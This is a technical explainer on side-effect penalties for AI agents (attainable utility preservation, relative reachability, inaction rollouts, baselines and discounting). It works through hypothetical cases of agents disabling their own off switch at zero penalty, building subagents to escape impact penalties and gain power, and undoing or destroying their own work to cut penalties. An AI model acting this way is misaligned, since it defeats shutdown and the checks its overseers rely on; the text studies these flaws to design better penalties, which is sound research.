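Attainable utility can count only losses and use one reward function per state, which gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues note that this version matches relative reachability as long as the agent cannot reach the state again later in the same episode.

The restriction on returning matters because a value function counts the reward from every visit. If the agent can reach a state in n steps and stay there, the state's attainable value is γⁿ/(1−γ), while its reachability is γⁿ. When every state can last, all values grow by the same factor, which a different λ can offset, but in a world with a moving belt the factor varies between states. At γ = 0.99, a state the agent can hold forever counts 100 times as much as an equally distant state that lasts one step and never recurs. Similarity-based reachability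 has the same bias toward lasting states, since with an all-or-nothing similarity it equals this attainable value multiplied by 1 − γ.

To build a relative reachability agent from AUP, Turner and colleagues used one such reward function per state and clipped the Q-values between 0 and 1. This reproduces γⁿ if the program clips at every learning update. Clipping only the final values would remove the effect of the discount in a small gridworld. At γ = 0.996, a state the agent can stay in is worth up to 250, and its value stays above 1 as far as 1,377 steps away, so every such state would count as fully reachable.

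Even when γ is close to 1, AUP's penalty with its usual random goals differs from its penalty with one goal per state. At such a γ, an agent pursuing a random goal heads for the best state it can reach and stays there. If N states are within reach and each has a random reward between 0 and 1, the highest reward averages N/(N+1). In the room with two vases, this average is 0.8 while both are whole, 0.67 after the agent breaks one, and 0.5 after it breaks both. Breaking one vase therefore reduces the agent's auxiliary value by 17 percent, and breaking both reduces it by 38 percent. The corresponding relative reachability penalties are 50 and 75 percent.

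The gap widens in larger environments. If an action cuts off 500 of 1,000 states, relative reachability still counts a loss of one half, but the expected best reward falls only from 0.999 to 0.998. When goals are random, a large environment has so many high-reward states that losing half of all states barely lowers the best available reward on average.

### Effects far from the agent

Turner pointed out a related limit in a comment on Victoria Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). He asked readers to imagine using AUP to penalize breaking vases on the other side of the planet, and wrote, "They'll never show up in optimal value calculations."

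If the agent can benefit from a vase only by going to it, discounting shrinks the vase's contribution with every step of the journey. If each step takes one second, a 20-hour journey takes 72,000 steps, and at γ = 0.996 the vase's contribution is effectively zero. Giving the distant vase half the weight of one within reach would require a γ of about 0.99999, but a five-step disruption would then have a weight of only 0.00005.

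Raising γ doesn't always help penalize distant losses, because an optimal value depends only on the best available plan. If an auxiliary goal rewards standing beside any intact vase and there is one in the room, the best plan never involves a distant one, so breaking the distant vase adds nothing to the penalty at any γ.

The remark doesn't hold for an auxiliary reward that is 1 whenever a particular distant vase is whole, because the auxiliary value would drop as soon as the vase broke, with no discount for the time needed to reach it. But the designer would have to know about the vase and write it into the reward, and AUP is meant to make listing such objects unnecessary. In the Game of Life experiments, the auxiliary reward came from a compressed encoding of what the agent observed, a 25-by-25-cell window around it. Damage outside the window could affect the auxiliary values only through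 what the agent might later see. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in that paper that an agent may have spatially distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the penalty. In the same comment, Turner distinguished stopping an AI from seizing catastrophic amounts of power from penalizing unwanted side effects, such as running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He usually had power in mind, and thought it was hopeless to control a superhuman agent's side effects without first preventing it from seeking power. For that purpose, it is right to leave out a vase that the agent can't use. A data centre on another continent still counts if the agent can take control of it over a network within a few steps, because the discount depends on the number of steps rather than physical distance.

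AUP does fall short here as a general penalty for side effects. Both AUP papers express the hope that an agent which preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the correct one. If the correct goal includes vases abroad, breaking them reduces how well the agent can achieve that goal, whether or not the loss affects the auxiliary goals. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes the limit more generally, noting that the futures AUP and the future-task method protect are the agent's own options. A person's loss of a vase affects the penalty only if it changes what the agent could achieve.

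Turner conceded that a full solution for side effects would need what the commenters called semantic structure, meaning information about what things in the world are and how much people care about them. Krakovna agreed that impact measures probably need it. She suggested that an agent might learn some of it by observing how people have arranged the world, and that designers could put it into the weights on different states or goals. Such a weight could offset the discount on a distant vase, but not where the vase makes no difference to the best plan, because the weight would then multiply a value difference of zero.

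In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) again treats impact regularization and power-seeking as separate technical problems. He presents AUP under the heading of impact and says the thesis offers no method that reliably prevents power-seeking. The discount is one obstacle to using AUP for that purpose. At γ = 0.996, an advantage that begins 1,000 steps from now has a weight of 0.018, so an agent could take an action that greatly increases its long-run power and incur almost no penalty.

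## Why can a one-step comparison miss a delayed effect, and what do rollouts add?

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent can incur a penalty for an action only at the step when it acts. The penalty compares the state after the action with the state that would have followed from doing nothing. If the harm comes later, these two states may still look almost the same, so the penalty can miss it. Inaction rollouts simulate what would follow from each state if the agent did nothing more. They catch many delayed harms, but they require a model of the environment, and a cutoff or a discount factor determines how much the later part of the simulation counts.

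### How a harm becomes part of the baseline

Suppose the robot drops a vase from a high window and the vase hits the ground 20 steps later. A simple deviation measure might be 1 when the vase is broken in the current state but whole in the baseline, and 0 otherwise. One step after the drop, the vase is in mid-air, and if the robot had idled instead, it would be on the windowsill. It is whole in both cases, so the penalty is 0. When the vase breaks, the stepwise baseline replaces only the robot's latest action with a no-op. That is too late to save the vase, so it is broken in the baseline too, and the penalty is again 0.

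A comparison with the inaction baseline would show the breakage. The stepwise baseline resets to the robot's current state at every step, so any harm already on its way looks like something that would have happened anyway.

Relative reachability and AUP penalize dropping the vase at the moment of release, because no policy can save it once it is falling, but they miss a harm that the agent could still prevent.

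### Optimal values assume a rescue

Suppose again that a moving belt will carry the vase over the edge in 30 steps and that rescuing it takes two. Reachability and auxiliary value are both calculated for the best available policy, which begins with the rescue. At a discount close to 1, the robot therefore incurs almost no penalty for putting the vase on the belt, even if it never rescues the vase.

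Under the inaction baseline, the penalty jumps once a rescue has become impossible. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot can avoid that jump. Its spare steps are the steps left before the vase falls, minus the steps it would need for a rescue. Idling uses up one spare step. Walking away uses up two, because the vase moves toward the edge while the robot moves away from the vase. If the robot walks away with one spare step left, a rescue becomes impossible, whereas a no-op would have left it just possible, so the robot incurs the full penalty for losing the vase.

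If the robot idles at that moment, it incurs no penalty, because its action and the baseline action are the same. At the next step, only an immediate rescue can save the vase, so walking away is no worse than a no-op and incurs no penalty for the loss. A robot that minimizes its penalties therefore has a reason to idle for that one step and then leave. The vase breaks, and the robot's total penalty is little more than the penalty for moving the vase two steps from its shelf.

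### The off-switch example

Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that can disable its own off switch. The only auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 for every step in which the agent is running and 0 after it has shut down. The agent shuts down after step 2 unless it disables the switch at step 1 or step 2. Their one-step penalty for disabling the switch at step 1 is zero, which the Q-values confirm. At γ = 0.996, they are:

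| When the agent decides | Q-value of disabling the switch | Q-value of the no-op | Penalty for disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Step 2, switch still working | 250 | 1 | 249 |

An agent that runs forever collects a discounted auxiliary reward of 1/(1−γ), or 250. After a no-op at step 1, the best policy for the auxiliary reward disables the switch at step 2, so the agent still collects 250. The Q-value of the no-op therefore assumes that the agent will disable the switch later, which would itself be a large effect. Step 2 is the last opportunity to disable the switch. A no-op then earns 1 for the current step and nothing afterwards, which is γ/(1−γ), or 249, less than the agent would collect by disabling the switch. An agent that gets more reward by continuing to run will therefore disable the switch at step 1, when doing so incurs no penalty.

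Turner and colleagues propose comparing the state after n no-ops with the state after the action and n−1 no-ops. With n = 2, the agent has shut down in one future and is still running in the other. The auxiliary values are 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the difference is 250. Dividing this by the value of running forever gives 1, the largest change that this auxiliary goal allows.

With the truncated difference the penalty would stay at 0 for any n, because disabling the switch only raises the auxiliary value.

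### Comparing the two futures at one later step

To evaluate an action, a program runs two inaction rollouts, one from the state the action led to and one from the stepwise baseline. The agent acts once and then idles in the first rollout, while in the second it idles from the start. If the environment is deterministic, the action causes every difference between the two futures.

The program then has to choose where along the rollouts to compare them. The planning agents in Turner and colleagues' experiments run both rollouts up to a cutoff at time step 9 and compare the auxiliary values of the resulting states. A lasting loss that has become unavoidable by then gets its full weight as of that step, whether it began one step after the action or eight. If the agent could still avert the loss at that point, the rollout adds almost nothing.

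A comparison nine steps ahead misses the loss of the vase on the 30-step belt, because the vase can still be rescued at that point and the value function is again calculated as if it will be. On an eight-step belt, the same comparison measures the full loss. An agent that can choose between the two belts therefore has a reason to use the slower one, even though both destroy the vase.

A single comparison also misses effects that end before it. If the robot blocks a doorway for five steps, both futures can look identical at step 9. A later comparison catches more late effects but also misses temporary effects that last longer. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that a one-step comparison is simple to compute, but object that it leaves out whatever happens afterwards, so they compare the futures at every later step.

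### Averaging over the whole rollout

Let V(s) be the reachability of some target state from s, or the value of s for some auxiliary goal. Let I(s) be the state that follows s after a no-op. Krakovna and colleagues define the *rollout value* of s as

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [ V(s) + γ·V(I(s)) + γ²·V(I(I(s))) + … ]

The penalty is then Σᵢ wᵢ · f( RVᵢ(s′ₜ) − RVᵢ(sₜ) ), which has the same form as before but uses rollout values instead of ordinary ones. The rollout discount is γ, and V has its own discount, γᵣ.

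The weights (1−γ)γᵏ add up to 1, so RV is a weighted average of V over the future. If nothing in the environment changes while the agent idles, RV equals V and the rollout doesn't change the penalty. If a program ended the simulation with probability 1−γ before each further no-op, (1−γ)γᵏ would be the probability of stopping after k no-ops, and RV would be the average value at the stopping point. The discount therefore acts as a random cutoff, which at γ = 0.99 comes after 99 no-ops on average.

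Suppose an action causes a loss of size L that first shows up in V after n no-ops and then never goes away. The two rollouts have equal values up to that point and differ by L from then on, so the difference between their rollout values is

(1 − γ) · (γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + …) · L = γⁿ · L

Each step of delay therefore multiplies the penalty by γ. The next table compares this decay with a cutoff nine steps ahead.

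| Delay before the loss shows up | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.996 | Cutoff after 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 20 steps | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 200 steps | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.00004 | 0.02 | 0 |

The delay n lasts until V falls, which can happen before the visible damage. On the 30-step belt, a robot that needs two steps to restore the vase loses its last chance to save it at the 29th no-op. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for putting the vase on the belt is therefore about 0.75·L, even with undiscounted reachability, for which a one-step comparison gives 0. The agent receives this penalty only once, when it puts the vase on the belt. Walking away later adds no penalty, because the vase ends up broken in both rollouts.

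If the loss lasts only m steps, the same sum gives γⁿ(1 − γᵐ)·L. An auxiliary discount gives a temporary loss a weight of the same form, but it applies to the wait for reward under the best policy. The rollout discount applies to the time the agent spends idle before the penalty measures what the best policy could still achieve.

The two discounts don't multiply for a harm that is already unavoidable. When the vase falls for 20 steps, a one-step comparison with an auxiliary discount of 0.99 gives its loss a weight of 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. That weight rises toward 1 as the rollout approaches the impact. If both discounts are 0.99, the average weight over the rollout is 0.99²⁰ · (1 + 20 × 0.01), or 0.98. Rollouts therefore bring an unavoidable harm closer to its full weight, as well as revealing avoidable ones.

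Averaging over the rollout before applying f lets gains and losses on the same goal cancel. Suppose a storeroom is 69 steps away, so its reachability is about 0.5 at γᵣ = 0.99. The robot opens a shortcut that raises the reachability to nearly 1 for 69 steps, after which the shortcut collapses and seals the room permanently. At a rollout discount of 0.99, the periods before and after the collapse each get half the weight. The rollout value is therefore still about 0.5, and the penalty is close to 0.

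Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the 2017 distance proposal, describes a stricter version in an online post, *(In)action rollouts*. This version applies f at each step of the rollout and adds up the results. With the truncated difference and the weights above, the sealed storeroom contributes a loss of about 0.25.

### Computing the sum

No program can add up infinitely many terms one by one, but the sum has a recursive form. Everything after its first term is γ times the rollout value of the next state, so

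RV(s) = (1 − γ)·V(s) + γ·RV(I(s))

The calculation can work backward from a state that no longer changes, where RV equals V. Suppose V is 1 while the robot can still save the vase and 0 afterwards, and a rescue becomes impossible after three no-ops. At γ = 0.99, the rollout value is 0 once the vase is lost, 0.01 one step earlier, 0.0199 two steps earlier and 0.0297 three steps earlier. A vase on its shelf has a rollout value of 1, so the penalty for putting it on the belt is 1 − 0.0297 = 0.9703, which matches the derived value of 0.99³.

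Krakovna and colleagues print a different recursion, RV(s) = (1 − γ)·(V(s) + γ·RV(I(s))), which multiplies the last term by an extra factor of 1 − γ and contradicts the sum it is supposed to follow from. If someone implemented this erroneous formula with γ = 0.99, each step of delay would multiply the weight of a loss by 0.0099 instead of 0.99. A loss two steps away would then count about one ten-thousandth as much as an immediate one, and the penalty would again miss nearly all delayed effects.

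Their recursion for unreachability has the same extra factor and another slip. It adds the reachability R(s₁; s₂) where the sum requires 1 − R(s₁; s₂). The correct form is

d(s₁; s₂) = (1 − γ)·(1 − R(s₁; s₂)) + γ·d(I(s₁); I(s₂))

Both sums match the explanation in the paper's text, so the recursions are probably misprints.

### What the agent has to know

To run a rollout, the agent only has to predict what happens when it does nothing, so a partial model is enough. But the model has to be accurate a long way ahead. The steps after the K-th have a combined weight of γᴷ, so to cover 99 percent of the total weight, a simulation has to run for about 460 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 1,150 steps at γ = 0.996, unless the environment settles down sooner. A rollout discount closer to 1 therefore catches later harms but requires a model that is accurate further ahead.

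Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of what no-ops lead to and left learning without such a model to future work. Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents access to the simulator. AUP agents can also learn by trial and error without a model, but Turner and colleagues wrote that it was not clear how to include delayed effects in that setting. A designer who adds rollouts to AUP gives up much of the advantage of learning without a model.

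The recursive form also requires a deterministic environment, because I(s) has to be a single state. In a random environment, a no-op can lead to several states. If a program simulates each future only once, a gust of wind may topple a vase in one rollout but not the other, and the agent incurs a penalty for a difference the wind caused. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong notes that, for the stepwise baseline in general, randomness makes the penalty a mixture of the agent's impact and the environment's unpredictability. Averaging over many simulated futures, or using the same random events in both rollouts, would reduce the problem, but using the same events requires a simulator the program controls. Because of randomness, Krakovna and colleagues' implementation could not handle an environment with an off switch, and they published no stepwise results for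 it.

### Penalties for staying on the road

A rollout assumes that the agent will do nothing from now on, rather than that it will do its best. This poorly describes an agent that has to keep acting to prevent an accident. Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline is too lenient on an agent driving a car on a winding road. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because a no-op leads to a crash.

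With rollouts, the agent may incur penalties for ordinary driving. Suppose the car would crash two steps from now if the agent idled, and that turning the wheel once and then idling would delay the crash by three steps. The two futures differ during those three steps. If L is the size of the change that a crash makes to some auxiliary value, the rollout difference at γ = 0.99 is 0.99² · (1 − 0.99³) · L, or about 0.03·L. With the absolute difference, the agent incurs this penalty each time it steers. After 35 such corrections, it has been penalized more for driving safely than it would be for a single change of size L. The truncated difference avoids the problem in this example because postponing a crash is a gain.

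Krakovna described repeated penalties of this kind as a general problem with inaction rollouts, one that still needed fixing. A similar problem arises when the task, such as running a bath, causes a delayed effect that the agent must deal with later.

A no-op that kept the car on the road would be a better baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a road-following policy for this example, but they concede that such a policy is hard to define without referring to a particular task.

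### The subagent objection

Armstrong raised a different objection in a series of posts. An agent might build a second machine, a *subagent*, to do the work on its behalf, and then take only no-ops. From then on, the stepwise penalty is zero whatever the subagent does, because the agent's action and the baseline action are the same. Only the steps of building the subagent can incur a penalty.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a gridworld where the agent can build a second robot, or subagent, from three pieces. The task reward comes when any robot reaches a blue button, and the only auxiliary reward comes when any robot reaches a red button. The penalty depends on changes in how well the agent could obtain the auxiliary reward. The agent programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then pursue the task freely. During those two turns, the agent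 can still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its auxiliary value hasn't changed and switching on the subagent incurs no penalty.

Krakovna replied in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that this was a problem of delayed effects, all of which a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses, with or without subagents. With rollouts, one simulated future contains an active subagent and the other does not. The agent is therefore penalized if the subagent's activity affects any of the auxiliary rewards, and the designer can choose rewards that the subagent is bound to affect. Her example was a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed. If the agent then idles, the world stays in that state unless the agent has already built a subagent.

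In this example the futures are guaranteed to differ, but with optimal values the difference is small. Without the subagent, the agent could still leave the original state by itself in one step, so at an auxiliary discount of 0.99 its value for this goal is only 1 percent lower there than in any other state.

Armstrong answered that showing that building a subagent incurs a penalty was not enough. The penalty has to be larger than for the other ways of doing the task. For the agent to do anything at all, the designer must set the weight β low enough to allow some useful actions, and building a subagent that controls the auxiliary values precisely might incur a smaller penalty than any of those. He also thought that a remedy would require a general definition of a subagent, which he considered impossible. In the illustrated post, he compares a subagent to a boulder rolling past the red button.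 Momentum determines the boulder's path just as a program determines the subagent's, so there is no obvious way for a penalty to distinguish which of them "could" have turned toward the button.

Krakovna disagreed about the definition because her example requires the designer to identify only the starting state. She agreed that the penalties needed comparing, and conceded that building a subagent could benefit the agent on the winding road, because handing over the driving would let it avoid the repeated penalties it incurs by continuing to act.

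### Can a subagent neutralize the rollouts?

In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong argued that a subagent could defeat the rollouts too. V after k no-ops measures how well the agent would do at the auxiliary goal if it idled for k steps and then pursued that goal as well as it could. In reality, the agent will idle forever. It could therefore program the subagent to act freely unless the agent begins to pursue the auxiliary goal, and in that case to help or hinder the agent just enough to keep every rollout value equal to its baseline.

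Krakovna asked what it meant for the agent to follow the auxiliary policy if it planned to build the subagent and then idle forever, and how it would choose the number of idle steps and the auxiliary goal. She also doubted that the subagent could hold the values at their baseline for every goal and every number of steps unless it did nothing. If the subagent's activity earned an auxiliary reward, building it would still incur a penalty.

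Armstrong replied that the agent never chooses a number of steps or a goal, since those appear only in the definition of the penalty. The practical question was how soon the subagent could tell whether the agent was following the course imagined in that definition. If it had to wait until the end of the idle period, it would have to remain able to control the agent's success at many different goals, but it could ignore the restrictions immediately if it could tell right away. Armstrong suggested that the agent could signal that it was not following the imagined course by replacing its first no-op with an almost equally harmless action, at a tiny penalty.

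The signal doesn't work against no-op rollouts, as a commenter called Gurkenglas pointed out under an early version of the illustrated post. Suppose the agent spins on the spot as its signal. The penalty for spinning compares a future in which the agent spins and then idles with one in which it only idles. In the first future, the subagent has received the signal and moves freely, while in the second it is still restricted. The penalty therefore includes the delayed release of the subagent, even though the signal itself is a tiny movement.

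Armstrong's corrected post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, states that the subagent is never completely free if the rollouts consist of no-ops, because the agent's real behaviour is then the same as the imagined idling and the subagent cannot tell them apart. The escape still works if the rollouts follow some policy other than the no-op used for the baseline. In the comments, Armstrong said that using the same policy for both is ideal.

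The rest of the objection concerns power. Once the agent has built the subagent and begun to idle, the stepwise baseline with no-op rollouts works like an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent was built. The subagent must not make changes that would disturb the agent's auxiliary values. But those values measure what the *agent* could obtain, and a subagent that doesn't take orders adds nothing to them. In one of Armstrong's examples, neither the agent nor its subagent may press a red button, but the subagent can acquire the ability to teleport, which the agent is not allowed to do.

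Armstrong concluded that subagents undermine AUP more than they undermine relative reachability. AUP is supposed to limit the agent's power, but the agent can get around that limit by giving the power to a machine it doesn't control. Truncated relative reachability penalizes the agent for losing options, even when a subagent takes them away.

The agent does not always need a second machine to evade the penalty. The illustrated post describes how it can do so by restricting its own future actions. For example, if it makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can pass close to the red button without becoming more able to reach it. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong traces a related fault to the same source. A penalty is time-inconsistent if the agent would now prefer its later self to act differently from how that later self will want to act. Armstrong considered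 whether the stepwise baseline, which resets at every step, caused the fault, and concluded that the cause was the optimization over the agent's own policies inside the value functions. Rollouts keep that optimization and only delay its start.

The discount may also let a subagent avoid the penalty by waiting. Suppose it does nothing for N steps, then earns a task reward of 1 and at the same moment causes a loss whose full penalty, including β, would be 2. With a cutoff nine steps ahead, waiting ten steps removes the penalty entirely. At a task discount of 0.996, the agent still keeps 96 percent of the reward's value.

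With a decaying rollout, the agent incurs a penalty of 2γᴺ for building the subagent and expects a reward worth γᴺ. If both discounts are the same, the penalty is twice the reward for every N, and waiting never makes the plan worthwhile. Krakovna and colleagues use one symbol for the task and rollout discounts, which is an advantage in this case. If the task discount is 0.996 and the rollout discount is 0.99, the penalty shrinks faster than the reward, and the plan becomes worthwhile once the subagent waits 115 steps. Equal discounts don't protect against plans with an immediate reward and a delayed harm. If both discounts are 0.99, the penalty for a harm 1,000 steps away is only 0.00004 of its full value, while the reward is undiscounted.

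## When does discounting make an agent undo its own work?

The inaction baseline catches delayed harms without rollouts, but it can also give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Undoing lowers the total penalty whenever the deviation measure assigns the finished work a value above zero. The task discount changes the size of this reduction but never turns it into an increase. The reachability discount can determine whether there is any reduction, because with the truncated difference, work that the agent could still reverse incurs a penalty only when γᵣ < 1.

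### The rescued vase

Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld to show the problem. A belt carries a vase toward its far end, where the vase will break. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps whatever the agent does. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and then stay put.

Under the inaction baseline, the vase breaks, because an idle agent would not have saved it. A whole vase therefore counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every remaining step. The agent can stop these penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, and it still keeps the reward of 50 it has already received. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that rescues things people have thrown away by mistake, collects its reward, and then disposes of them anyway. They also mention building a car and immediately taking it apart.

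The task reward usually doesn't prevent this. Lindner and colleagues explain that designers tend to reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt. Designers often want the task done for its consequences, such as the vase staying whole, but rewarding each one is impractical. The agent loses no reward by reversing an unrewarded consequence, and the penalty gives it a reason to do so.

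### When undoing pays

Suppose the agent has just collected its reward and T steps remain. Suppose also that the deviation stays at d for as long as the vase is safe. If the agent leaves the vase where it is, its remaining penalties add up to

βd · (1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = βd(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

where γ is the task discount. If the agent undoes the rescue, and the environment matches the baseline again after m steps, it incurs only the first m of these penalties, for a total of βd(1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ). Undoing therefore saves

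βd(γᵐ − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

The m steps include the time the vase takes to reach the end of the belt and any steps the agent needs to return to where it would have been standing.

The saving is positive whenever d > 0 and m < T, for example when T = 17, m = 5, d = 0.05, β = 10 and γ = 0.99.

| What the agent does | Task reward | Total penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
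| Rescues the vase and keeps it safe | 50 | 7.85 | 42.15 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back | 50 | 2.45 | 47.55 |

The best plan is to rescue the vase and then destroy it. Raising β doesn't help, because it increases the penalty for keeping the vase safe by more than the penalty for putting it back. Above a β of about 204, the penalty for even the brief rescue exceeds 50, and the agent leaves the vase on the belt. No positive β makes the agent rescue the vase and keep it safe.

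A lower task discount factor makes the saving smaller but doesn't eliminate it. At γ = 0.5, the agent saves only 0.03 by putting the vase back. At γ = 0.99 in an episode that never ends, it saves 47.5, almost as much as the original reward.

How much penalty the agent avoids by undoing its work depends on how many steps remain, not on how long ago it did the work. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, that reversing an old change can do severe harm because people may have made decisions that rely on it. The inaction baseline doesn't account for those decisions unless the deviation measure happens to register them.

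Undoing can also cost task reward. If each of the m steps costs c, undoing pays only if

βd(γᵐ − γᵀ) > c(1 − γᵐ)

In the example with c = 1, the agent loses 4.90 by undoing its work and gains 5.40, so it still puts the vase back. It would stop doing so if d fell below about 0.045. Krakovna and colleagues' vase environment has no movement cost, so any d above zero is enough to make the agent put the vase back.

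### How the reachability discount decides whether d is zero

With the truncated difference and γᵣ = 1, the agent incurs no penalty for rescuing the vase if it can reverse the rescue. The agent can still reach every broken-vase state reachable from the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt and waiting, so, as Krakovna and colleagues write, "there is nothing to offset".

The same reasoning applies to any deterministic environment. The agent can already reach any state it could reach after its next step, because it can take that step first, so the set of reachable states can shrink as the agent acts but can't grow. If an option is lost under the undiscounted measure, no action can bring it back, so the agent can't reduce the penalty by undoing its work.

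When γᵣ is below 1, the agent incurs a penalty for the m steps it would need to reach the baseline state. That state contributes 1 − γᵣᵐ to the sum.

The next table gives the deviation for m = 5. To keep the arithmetic short, relative reachability here averages over just two states, the rescued vase and the broken one.

| Deviation measure | γᵣ = 1 | γᵣ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 0 | 0.049 |
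| Relative reachability, truncated difference | 0 | 0.025 |
| Relative reachability, absolute difference | 0.5 | 0.525 |

With the absolute difference, the agent incurs a penalty for being able to reach the whole-vase state, which is unreachable from the baseline. This penalty doesn't depend on travel time, so setting γᵣ to 1 barely reduces it. The absolute difference can discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, but when combined with the inaction baseline, it also gives the agent a strong reason to undo a rescue.

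AUP normally uses the absolute difference, so it has the same problem. Switching to the truncated difference would not bring its deviation to exactly zero. If an auxiliary goal gives a steady reward while the vase is broken, an agent with a whole vase would have to wait m steps for that reward and would lose a fraction 1 − γᵐ of the goal's value, where γ is now the auxiliary discount. AUP requires this discount to be below 1, so some loss always remains.

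Moving γᵣ closer to 1 without reaching it can still be enough to stop the agent from undoing its work if acting reduces its reward. With unreachability, a β of 10 and a loss of 1 reward per step of movement, undoing reduces the penalty by about 5.3 at γᵣ = 0.99, which is more than the 4.90 reward lost by moving. At γᵣ = 0.996, it reduces the penalty by only 2.1, so undoing is no longer worthwhile. (The true reductions are slightly larger, at 6.2 and 2.5, because the deviation shrinks as the agent approaches the baseline state.) Raising β to 100 at γᵣ = 0.996 makes undoing worthwhile again. Only a γᵣ of exactly 1 removes the incentive for every β.

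Even then, the agent has no reason to protect the vase it rescued. Once the vase has broken in the baseline, smashing the rescued one removes no option that the baseline still offers, so the penalty stays at zero. If going around the vase would later take an extra step, the agent will smash it.

### Why the stepwise baseline removes the incentive

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent incurs a penalty for the rescue when it takes the vase off the belt, which is also when it receives the reward. At the next step, a no-op would leave the vase where it is, so the agent can do nothing without further penalty. Putting the vase back would not cancel the first penalty. With inaction rollouts, it would add a second one, because the vase would later break if the agent put it back but stay whole if the agent left it alone. The agent would also incur a penalty for smashing the rescued vase,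 since a no-op would have left it whole.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to avoid penalizing a single action repeatedly, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it for the same reason.

A designer who wants to penalize changes that are slow to reverse therefore needs the stepwise baseline, as Krakovna and colleagues conclude. The alternative is to penalize only irreversible losses, using the inaction baseline and the truncated difference with γᵣ set to 1.

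Both options have drawbacks. With the first, stepwise option, the designer needs rollouts to catch delayed harms, and the agent loses its reason to clean up after itself even where people would want it to, such as by closing a door it left open. With the second, an agent can block a doorway for an hour, or break something that will take a week to mend, without any penalty. For AUP, only the stepwise option completely removes the incentive for the agent to undo its own work, because AUP's deviation is above zero at every permitted discount.

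### Rewarding the result

A designer can also keep the inaction baseline and make the agent lose reward if it undoes its work. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, instead of only at the step that completes it. In the vase example, the agent would receive a reward of 1 at each step while the vase is whole.

Let ρ be this reward per step. If the agent puts the vase back and it breaks after m steps, the agent loses

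ρ(γᵐ − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

The penalty that undoing avoids has the same factor, (γᵐ − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), so the factor cancels in the comparison. Keeping the vase is therefore better whenever ρ > βd, regardless of the task discount, the time remaining or how long the undoing takes. With d = 0.05 and a reward of 1 per step, keeping the vase is better only if β is below 20.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this approach. First, the states after the task is complete can have harmful side effects of their own, and a reward large enough to prevent undoing may also make the agent pursue those states despite the harm. Second, some tasks have no distinct state of completion and yield reward at various points along the way. Third, the continuing reward gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.5 per step is worth 50 in an endless episode, as much as the original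 reward for the rescue, and the agent would lose whatever remained of it on shutdown. Lindner and colleagues regard offsetting as an unsolved problem.

If the designer can't change the reward, another option is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. The imagined inaction begins at the last rewarded state, and the baseline then moves on with each no-op. A baseline fixed at that state would be a starting-state baseline and would give the agent a reason to interfere with later events. Flo's Alignment Newsletter summary of Krakovna's post on baseline choices first described the method as setting the baseline to the last rewarded state, and Krakovna corrected the wording.

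After the rescue, the restarted baseline contains an unbroken vase off the belt, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back on the belt. This works only if task rewards are rare and mark real achievements. If the agent gets a reward at every step, the baseline restarts every time and becomes the stepwise baseline. Restarting also makes earlier actions part of the baseline, so the designer would still need inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode to catch delayed effects, as Krakovna notes.

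### How repeated penalties reward finishing sooner

In many environments, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, so an agent that has caused a lasting deviation can stop the penalties by reaching it, without undoing the deviation.

Take an agent making an omelette, and suppose that breaking the eggs causes an unavoidable deviation d. If it finishes after N more steps, and incurs a penalty at every step from now until the end, the total is

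βd · (1 + γ + … + γᴺ) = βd(1 − γᴺ⁺¹)/(1 − γ)

With βd = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the total penalty is 9.5 if the agent takes 20 more steps and 5.2 if it takes 10. Suppose the agent can finish in 10 steps instead of 20 by knocking over a vase, which adds a second deviation from now until the end. The quicker route has a lower total penalty as long as the second deviation is less than 82 percent of the first. In that case, the agent has a reason to break the vase even without the benefit of an earlier task reward.

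The cause is clearer if we treat the end of an episode as a final state that the agent never leaves. The agent then receives that state's rewards and penalties at every step instead of once, so they must be multiplied by 1 − γ to keep its total reward unchanged. The weight on the deviation therefore drops from β to β(1 − γ) as soon as the agent finishes, which makes it 100 times smaller at γ = 0.99.

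The future-task method avoids this drop by using a weight of β(1 − γ) at ordinary steps and β at the end. For a deviation that begins now and lasts until the episode ends after N steps, the total is

βd · [ (1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹) + γᴺ ] = βd · [ (1 − γᴺ) + γᴺ ] = βd

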